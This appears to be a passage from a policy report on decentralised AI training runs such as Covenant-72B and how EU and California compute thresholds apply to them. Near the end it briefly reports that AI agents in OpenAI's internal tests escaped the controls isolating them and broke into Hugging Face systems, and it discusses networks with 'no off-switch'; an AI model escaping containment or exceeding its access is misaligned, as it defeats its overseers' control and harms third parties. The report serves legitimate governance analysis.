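Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, compared with about five-sixths in INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those speeds are too slow for updates of this size. Downloading 19 updates of 2 gigabytes each would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, and doing it in 70 seconds requires more than 4 gigabits per second. The figures would roughly agree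 if the limits were in megabytes instead of megabits. Most participants therefore probably had data-centre-grade connections, and a home connection would have left expensive chips idle for much longer.

### How good the model was

The next table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier decentralised models and two that a single organisation trained in the ordinary way. Scores are percentages of correct answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. ARC-Challenge tests school science, and the other two measure everyday reasoning.

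| Model | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Psyche Consilience, 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion (central) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (central) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

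Covenant-72B was far ahead of the earlier decentralised models and close to the centrally trained ones. Its lead on MMLU came from the last 14 billion tokens, which were higher-quality text that included many examples of instructions and answers. Before that stage it scored 62.5, below both centrally trained models. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because developers have become better at filtering web text since Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. For 17 nodes, the naive rule for how adding nodes reduces efficiency predicts a loss equivalent to dividing the compute by about 1.7, and better data could easily hide a loss of that size.

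Clark judged that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, but by 2026 it was far behind the leading models.

### Who could have stopped it

No authority tried to stop the run, and no single participant was essential to it. But the run depended on several organisations that an authority could have identified.

| Point of control | Role in the run | Likely effect of an order to stop |
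|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | Wrote the software, prepared the data, adjusted the training | The run loses its engineers, though others could continue from a saved copy |
| The leading validator | Selected updates and kept the saved copies of the model | Training halts until another validator takes over |
| Cloudflare | Stored the updates that participants exchanged | Training halts until participants agree on other storage |
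| Bittensor's token payments | Covered participants' costs | Participants leave as their losses grow |
| Hugging Face | Hosts the finished weights | New downloads stop there, but existing copies remain |

The coordinating team, Covenant AI, mattered most. When fewer participants than expected joined, it held the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, constant for 13,500 steps so that the run could last longer. Later, when progress stalled, the team reduced the size of the outer step. It also shortened the time allowed for each round when participants found ways to work faster. Without engineers to make these decisions, the run might have continued, but the result would probably have been worse.

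The validators were a weak point even without interference. *Checkpoint-One* reports that the validator with the largest stake keeps the saved copies of the model that newcomers need to join. Early in the run, validators' machines ran out of memory, causing some participants to lose their place.

An order to the participants themselves would have been much harder to deliver. The blockchain identifies them only by account number, and accounts can change hands, so the figure of 70 participants is a minimum. To identify them, an authority would have needed records from the companies that rented out or hosted the machines.

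### Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor

A dispute in April 2026 showed how much power some of these parties had. On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Three people jointly hold the keys for upgrading the network, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled the group. Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own channels, and selling tokens to put pressure on it.

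Steeves denied most of this. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, he said he had no special power to suspend payments. He had sold some of his subnet holdings, and under Bittensor's rules any such sale lowers the payments a subnet receives. He also said he had only briefly stopped Dare from deleting critical posts. Dare had a financial interest in the outcome too, having sold about $10 million worth of tokens within hours of the announcement.

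Both accounts weaken the claim that nobody was in control. Dare's implies that one man could cut off a subnet's income, while Steeves's implies that any sufficiently large investor could reduce it. The price of Bittensor's main token also fell by 15% within two hours of the announcement, which reduced the value of participants' pay.

The training was already complete, so the departure doesn't show whether a run in progress would have survived. But Steeves launched a new training project on the same subnet four days later, and according to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*, some of the people behind the old project moved to OpenAgents' own training network. If an authority closed one such team, its participants and engineers might regroup elsewhere, although no group has yet resumed training on the same scale.

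Bittensor has since changed who can control a subnet. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026) describes a system in which people lock up tokens for months or years to gain a score that declines over time. Whoever has the highest score controls the subnet, so a challenger can replace the current owner. If a regulator held a subnet's owner responsible for a training run, the owner might change before the run ended.

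### The "no off-switch" problem

Kryś and colleagues worry about a network with none of these points of control. Machines would join without anyone's approval, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs and reorganise when some failed. If the resulting model proved dangerous, no one could halt its training, and if the same network also ran it, no one could halt its use. They consider the problem worse for AI agents, and note that developers of decentralised AI recognise it but have no clear solution.

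They also give the main reply, which is that publishing a model's weights does not let everyone use it on a large scale. That takes specialised hardware that most people cannot afford and that usually sits in large clusters. A government could intervene at those clusters even after losing control of the weights.

The reply works better for some dangers than for others. Stored as 16-bit numbers, Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes and fits on a single machine of the kind that each participant contributed. Someone who needs only one copy, for example to get instructions for something harmful, therefore doesn't need a cluster. Large-scale use does require one. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 1.45 × 10¹¹ FLOP for this model. A million copies writing 50 tokens per second would need more than 7,000 H100s at full speed, and several times as many in practice, because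 generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

However, the chips that run a model do not have to be in one place. Copies that serve different users do not need to communicate, so running a model is even easier to spread out than training it. The total number of chips is still limited. Controls on running a model therefore depend more on knowing who owns or rents chips, and on the companies that sell access to models, than on finding large data centres.

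Several machines can also share one copy of a model that is too large for any of them. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, ran a model of up to 75.8 billion parameters split between three machines on the public internet. Ordinary language models split this way send data through every machine for each token, which is slow over long distances. Their design instead produces an entire passage in one pass. The test measured whether the machines could handle a model of that size. The models they trained were tiny, so the method has yet to produce a useful large model.

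### How far such runs can grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used for leading models had been growing fivefold a year. The decentralised runs still used about a thousandth as much compute. At those rates, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years, or five and a half by Epoch AI's own estimate.

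To judge whether the growth could last, Epoch AI compared such networks with three much larger pools of computing power.

| Comparison | Size | Training run it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if the money bought AI chips |
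| The world's stock of AI chips | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | Depends on how many are available |

Each comparison has limits. Kryś and colleagues note that Folding@home's work differs from AI training, so its speed does not carry over directly. Much of that speed came from about 280,000 graphics chips, and many home machines could not hold a large model. Bitcoin's equipment is useless for training, so that comparison shows only how much investment a token can attract. Running 1% of the world's chip stock for 100 days at a third of its rated speed would provide about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest run known at the end of 2025, but owners of idle chips usually have better-paying uses for them.

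From the first two comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that their rapid growth could continue for three to six years. It did not expect them to catch up with the leading companies this decade. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres, but this figure is too high. The length of the rounds and the amount of text per round imply only 7 or 8 × 10¹⁶, about 4,000 times slower than those data centres. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's own estimate that Folding@home was 30 times larger than Covenant AI's network.

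The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, about 21 times what Covenant-72B used. At 20-fold annual growth, decentralised runs would reach that level in log(21) / log(20) ≈ 1.0 years, around March 2027.

Recent growth has been slower than that, and fast growth was easier in 2020, when the runs were tiny. Training compute grew eightfold from INTELLECT-1, in late 2024, to Covenant-72B about 15 months later. This is roughly a fivefold increase per year, no faster than growth at the leading companies. At this rate, decentralised runs would take nearly two more years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

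Cost is one reason to expect further slowing. A run 21 times as large would cost around $40 million to $80 million at the same prices, and people would have to keep buying the tokens that fund it. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that token prices and the cost of B200 GPUs already left participants little room to improve their performance.

Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Finishing in 100 days would take almost 300 participants of the same size, fifteen times as many as the run ever combined at once. Using fewer, larger participants would avoid part of that loss, but 20 companies with hundreds of chips each would be much easier to regulate than thousands of volunteers.

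Meanwhile, small organisations with chips under central control have started larger training runs. Open Athena's Marin project has ten full-time staff and publishes its work as it goes. In August 2026 it began training a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). This requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the compute of Covenant-72B.

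### What later runs achieved

After Covenant AI left, Steeves promised to train a trillion-parameter model on the same subnet, now renamed Teutonic. "We are going to train 1 Trillion," he wrote in a message quoted by TAO Daily. BlockEden.xyz reports that the training was planned to take roughly four weeks. If every parameter were active, training the model on only as much text as Covenant-72B used would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in four weeks, the network would have had to run about 40 times as fast as it did for Covenant-72B, which is slightly faster than Folding@home at its peak. A mixture-of-experts model would need less compute.

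The subnet instead produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters in August 2026. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes a contest in which participants each tried to improve the current best model in any way they liked, rather than sharing a training run. A challenger replaced the best model only if a statistical test showed that it predicted text better. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests in 70 days. The final model scored 75.3 on MMLU, beating Covenant-72B with less than an eighth of the parameters. However, participants chose their own data, and the page includes no analysis of whether that data contained test questions. TAO Daily has also reported plans for a 24-billion-parameter model on the subnet.

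Any rule based on training compute is hard to apply to this contest. Participants did not have to report how much text or hardware they used, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D cannot be completed without a value for D, the amount of training text. It is also unclear whether the total should include the losing challengers' compute.

Other projects have split large models between machines so that each participant needs only one chip. Orion-100B trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 single chips in five US data centres, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one building. Participation cost as little as $1.25 an hour per chip. But the test lasted only two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens. It used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. The organisers also rented the chips themselves, so the run was distributed but not decentralised. Victor, in *Bittensor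 This Week*, reports a demonstration of a model with 176 billion parameters on four machines connected over the internet.

These projects show that parameter count is a poor measure of progress. None has published a total compute figure higher than Covenant-72B's.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

After pre-training, developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines much better than pre-training does. Prime Intellect did this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, using more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open model with 32 billion parameters. A small group of training nodes sent out the current version of the model. The other nodes used it to generate many attempts at each problem and sent them back, and software scored them. The training nodes then adjusted the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

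The nodes that generate attempts send back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, whereas each Covenant-72B update was 2 gigabytes. These nodes also need less memory because they run the model without training it. They still have to download new versions of the model, but can keep working with one that is two to five steps old while the next arrives.

Generating attempts also accounts for most of the computation. The model could learn nothing from a group of attempts that all scored the same, so INTELLECT-2 discarded these groups and had to generate more attempts. The scattered nodes used four times as much compute as the training nodes, but whoever controlled the training nodes could still have ended the run.

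It is less clear whether the method produced a better model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from, though this may be due to reinforcement learning methods in general rather than the use of scattered machines. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Still, a decentralised project that starts from a company's open model does not have to pay for pre-training, so its models may improve faster than the size of its own training runs suggests.

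### The case for decentralised training

Supporters of decentralised training want more people to be able to build and use advanced AI. Covenant AI published the finished model and several intermediate versions under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Participation in the training was less open because the hardware was expensive. Projects that split a model between single chips could lower that barrier if they complete a full training run.

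Kryś and colleagues also consider cheap, collectively owned models a possible safeguard against people and countries losing their economic and political influence. Clark thinks decentralised training could shift power from the largest laboratories to a wider group, but only if it catches up with those laboratories. He can imagine it producing many of the models that run on people's own devices, while companies run the strongest models in the cloud. The dispute at Bittensor suggests that control can stay concentrated even when the chips are spread out.

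Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models remain far behind the leading ones and defences against misuse improve in the meantime.

Decentralised training may have its clearest advantage with private data. People and companies hold a lot of data, such as conversations and recordings from cars, that they do not want to give to an AI developer. Participants could train on this data where it is stored and share only the resulting updates. This could produce models better suited to local needs, and countries could cooperate on a model without sending their data abroad. But training on private data would be hard to combine with Covenant-72B's open admission. Gauntlet caught cheats by testing each update on the text assigned to its sender, and a validator cannot do that with data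 the sender keeps secret.

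## Training-compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both regulate AI developers according to how much compute was used to train a model. The thresholds apply regardless of where the chips were, so distributing a training run does not exempt it. Distribution does make the laws harder to enforce, because authorities mostly learn the total from the developer, and a decentralised run may have no developer in the ordinary sense.

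### What the two laws count

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act therefore treats the model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

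California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't get below the threshold by switching number formats.

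Counting the compute from every training stage matters for distributed training because distributed machines handle reinforcement learning better than any other stage. On a natural reading of both laws, the compute these machines use to generate attempts at tasks, as in INTELLECT-2, counts towards the total.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on calculating the total. A developer can use the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, or multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. The guidelines allow either estimate to be off by up to 30%. The first method suits a decentralised run better because it doesn't require knowing what hardware the participants used. The 12% uncertainty in Covenant-72B's token count is well within the permitted error.

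Both laws count the operations a developer performs, regardless of how much each contributes to the model. Distributed runs waste some of their compute, so they reach a threshold with a weaker model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates runs on many small sites with slow internet connections. Its figures imply that one such run would use about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce a model that an efficient single-site run could match with 6.4 × 10²⁴. Only the distributed run would exceed the EU threshold. At a larger scale, 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread over thousands of sites would be equivalent to only 2.1 × 10²⁵ used efficiently at one site. Part of the loss occurs because small sites have too little memory for a model of the ideal size. These figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that a fixed threshold is stricter for distributed runs than for single-site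 ones.

### Duties under the EU Act

The EU has a second, lower figure. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This is only an indicator. For example, a model above 10²³ FLOP that only transcribes speech would not count as general-purpose.

Providers of general-purpose models have had four main duties since August 2025. They must:

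- keep technical documentation of the model
- inform companies that build products on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that the model will reach it. Large companies plan their compute months in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate it before the main run begins. Estimating is harder for the organiser of a decentralised run, who may set a target without knowing how many machines will join or how long they will stay. If the run continues for as long as people contribute, the organiser may learn only partway through that the duty to notify applies.

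The notification starts a procedure in which the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also act without a notification. It may designate a model trained with less compute based on its capabilities or reach, using criteria that include test results, the number of parameters and the number of users. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model.

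The Act gave the Commission the power to fine these providers from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

### California's revenue test

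SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers and defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Most of a developer's duties depend on the revenue test. HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) explains that every frontier developer has some transparency duties and must respect whistleblower protections. Smaller developers publish a report that a California Assembly analysis describes as "high-level", and they must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

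Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The law prescribes no particular safety standards, according to the Assembly's analysis, but a developer has to explain what, if anything, it does about the risks.

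Penalties under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can seek them, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers that train frontier models also have duties under the law, but it provides no fine for ignoring most of them.

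New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Amendments in 2026 replaced the cost threshold with California's revenue test, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to have enacted a law on frontier AI.

No federal statute contains a training-compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have brought back the 10²⁶ threshold and required developers to submit their models for government testing. The current discussion draft of the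 Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced in Congress, could remove the state thresholds. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

### Covenant-72B under both laws

Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, falls between the thresholds.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other test | Covenant-72B's compute |
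|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | 4.8 times the threshold |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | about 1/21 of it |
| California, frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations | None | about 1/208 of it |
| California and New York, large developer | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | about 1/208 of it |

Covenant-72B is very likely a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act because it generates text. Publishing weights online for Europeans to download can count as placing a model on the market. The Act exempts models with an open licence like Covenant-72B's from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, but it still requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Covenant AI could write that summary because it prepared the data. The organisers of a run that trains on participants'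 private data might be unable to, because nobody would have seen all the text.

The exemption for open models does not apply if the provider makes money from the model, for instance by charging for access. Covenant-72B is free to download, but a cryptocurrency network paid for the training, and investors could profit if the model's success raised the price of the network's tokens. The guidelines do not cover this arrangement. Payment for computing work seems different from payment for the model, though the Commission could disagree.

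No part of SB 53 applies to Covenant-72B. At the prices its participants paid, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, would cost roughly $400 million to $800 million, before counting the efficiency lost by adding more machines. That is too expensive for decentralised projects for now. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is much more attainable because a run of that size would cost a tenth as much.

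### Who answers for a collective model

The EU Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the consortium's coordinator, but in some cases may be the consortium itself. A website that only hosts the weights for someone else does not become the provider.

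This rule works well for the decentralised runs that exist. Covenant AI ran the project and published the result in its own name, so it is the obvious provider, and the people who supplied chips are more like contractors. The rule would work less well for the leaderless networks that some developers hope to build, which Kryś and colleagues describe as having "no obvious point of accountability". Without a coordinator, the Commission would have to treat the whole network as the provider, but a network that is not a legal entity has no officers to respond to the Commission. The best remaining candidate might be whoever first published the finished weights under a name, though that person may have done little of the training and know little about it.

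California's definition of a frontier developer could leave a gap, because it covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Someone who organises a run of 10²⁶ operations qualifies, since the law includes anyone who "initiated the training", but a participant who supplies a twentieth of the compute does not. If no one organised the run, there could be a frontier model with no frontier developer. A court might treat the participants as one association, but the text does not require it to.

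The revenue test is a second problem, because a network with no revenue can never be a large frontier developer, however big its model. The law adds a company's revenue to that of its affiliates, which are companies under common control. Twenty independent companies with $100 million in revenue each could train a frontier model together without any of them meeting the test. It is also unclear whether newly issued tokens count as revenue. The test protects start-ups and universities from heavy paperwork, and it assumes that only rich companies can afford to train a frontier model. That assumption is reasonable at today's prices, but it would be wrong for a well-funded network.

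Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a group that improved it could use nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times the compute of Covenant-72B, without becoming its provider. Meta would keep its duties for the original. The rule exempts thousands of small developers who adapt open models from provider duties, but it also lets a decentralised project work on a model far above the EU threshold with no duties of its own. California's wording leads to a similar result, because a modifier who adds a little training has not personally used 10²⁶ operations.

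### How an authority would find out

A company that splits a training run between its own data centres still has the same duties and keeps records that prove the total compute used. But an outsider cannot easily detect a false report. The title of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach behind SB 53. Companies decide how to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This approach assumes that those bodies know which companies to check.

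Rahman estimated what it would cost a developer to escape notice, assuming that the developer deliberately broke the law and kept every site below the size at which any proposal would require registration. The hardware would cost about $31 million for a run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP of single-site training, and about $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Failing to report either run would be illegal, but Rahman points out that a government can't apply its rules to models and hardware it doesn't know about.

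These costs make the higher threshold much easier to enforce than the lower one. Buying $3.8 billion of chips involves suppliers, banks, landlords and hundreds of employees, any of whom could reveal the purchase. A $31 million purchase is small enough to resemble ordinary business, but the resulting model would be comparatively weak, equal to one from an efficient run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who wanted a model of that quality could instead download one that a company had already released.

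Rahman's recommended countermeasures include whistleblowing and financial investigations. SB 53 supports whistleblowing by protecting employees who report dangers, whatever their employer's revenue, but only if their jobs involve dealing with safety risks. It would not protect a volunteer who contributed a machine to a decentralised run and noticed something wrong.

Open projects are easier to check in that anyone can count the parameters of a published model, although the project still has to supply the number of training tokens. An authority that suspects this number is too low can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Unexpectedly high scores would justify an inquiry but would not prove under-reporting, because better data can produce the same scores with less compute.

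To ensure that there is someone to contact, the EU Act also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before releasing a general-purpose model. Open models are exempt only below the systemic-risk threshold, so if a decentralised project passed 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider would need a European representative who could receive requests and hand over documents. An organised project can easily comply. A leaderless project without a representative would be in violation, but the Commission would still have to identify a person or organisation to fine.

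### Dean Ball's case against thresholds

In autumn 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that compute thresholds would not last. His essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, used "decentralized training" for any run across several data centres, including runs by a single company.

Most of Ball's argument concerns changes in cost and efficiency. Compute becomes cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Lawmakers can raise the threshold to spare them, but developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so the higher threshold misses models as capable as those the original one covered. Ball's example was GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

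Ball also pointed to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which give better answers when they spend longer on a question. They use this extra compute after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. He thought neither version of o1 then available was likely to have met the definition in SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed.

Ball's argument about location is more tentative. He asked, "How many ways are there to slice up 10^26 floating-point operations?" He worried that developers could hide the full scale of a run from the state, although he did not expect the leading companies to do so. His detailed example was a rule requiring data centres to identify large customers, which a developer could get around by dividing a run so that it was only a small customer at each facility.

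That objection is strong against rules that apply to each facility but much weaker against the laws discussed here. Dividing 10²⁶ operations between four data centres or four million computers doesn't change the total, which the developer still has to report. Ball is right that the state can see less of a distributed run, but a well-known company with large revenue would take a serious risk by lying about it. In 2024 Ball considered thresholds adequate for covering the handful of largest companies. Greater efficiency is a harder problem, because it lets a developer stay below the threshold while reporting truthfully.

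### Most Claude models of 2026 fell below 10²⁶ FLOP

The clearest evidence yet of that problem came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. They included models that had advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

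*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which leaves little room for hidden stages of training. The word "most" still allows for exceptions, and forum member Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold.

Anthropic's models are probably not unusual in this respect. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, which would also put it below California's threshold. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many leading models SB 53 covers.

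Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company such as Anthropic can therefore be subject to the law even if most of its models are not. For example, it must publish a report with each new frontier model, but would not have to for a capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

McCandlish linked the gap to a security incident earlier in the year. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that AI agents in its internal tests escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold. But SB 53 also counts a loss of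 control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in might have gone unreported even under a lower compute threshold.

Anthropic supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

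Dividing the threshold by ten would make up for a little over two years of progress in algorithms, if that progress continued at its past pace. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and a tenfold cut equals log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings. At that pace, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. The estimate comes from older models and is uncertain, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore need another cut before 2029.

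None of this depends on where the chips are, but it affects decentralised training in two ways. Decentralised runs could reach a California threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year or two if they keep growing. Better algorithms would also let a scattered network build a more capable model with the machines it has, if the companies' methods become public. Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement, would require developers to share such advances publicly, on the assumption that authorities monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN and another forum member worried that training a leading model takes less compute than the plan assumes, which would make secret projects easier and limit how long a pause under the agreement could last.

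### Filters, tests and rules for companies

Defenders of compute thresholds usually want regulators to use them to identify models that deserve a closer look, then judge how dangerous those models are by other means. Developers can calculate training compute before they start training, unlike a test score, and it costs little to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which provided the basis for SB 53 according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*, favoured compute over other measures of a model's cost but advised combining it with further criteria.

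A threshold can be low if crossing it only means filling in a short form, because covering a few harmless models then does little damage. SB 53 partly follows this logic by giving smaller companies lighter duties. But it applies only above its compute threshold, so it does not cover a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the developer is rich. The EU AI Act handles this better because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk.

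Proposals from 2026 rely more on what a model can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a federal proposal, would have US agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of "frontier-defining models" before release. Testing avoids both of Ball's main objections because the results do not depend on where or how efficiently the developer trained the model.

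Testing has its own weaknesses. Examiners need access to the model, and training may be complete by the time it shows a dangerous ability. If the weights are open, testing after publication is too late to prevent copying. Some decentralised projects publish intermediate versions, as Covenant AI did, and an authority could test those during the run, but a group that wanted to avoid attention would not publish them.

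Another candidate for the threshold metric is pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to set shared limits on AI progress. It has an advantage over FLOP for distributed runs because it reflects the quality the run achieved, including any decline caused by averaging across many nodes. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warned that it leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. A legal limit based on pretraining loss would encourage developers to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which is the easiest stage to distribute over distant machines.

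Rules can also apply to the company instead of the model. California's government proposed a step in this direction in November 2026, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent checks throughout training and deployment. A company could not escape these duties by dividing a run between sites or by training an excellent model with little compute. But a network with no company behind it could escape them, so the model's total compute may remain the better test for such networks, provided that the law names someone to report it.

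California will soon have to decide whether to keep its threshold. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the Department of Technology until 1 January 2027 to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, which the legislature would have to adopt. Lawyers expected this yearly review to keep the law from covering too many developers. Orrick warned in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing could push more models over the threshold. McCandlish's disclosure points to the opposite problem, that the law could miss strong developers. Both can happen at once if weak developers get much more compute while strong ones become more efficient.

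The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists criteria for the review, and compute meets some better than others. Developers should be able to tell early and easily whether the law covers them, which a FLOP count allows. Outsiders should also be able to verify the answer, but they currently can't, either for Claude, which one company trains, or for a model trained by people who don't know each other. Covenant AI has published more of the numbers needed for verification than Anthropic has.

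## The 2023 US cluster-reporting rule and proposals to limit links between chips

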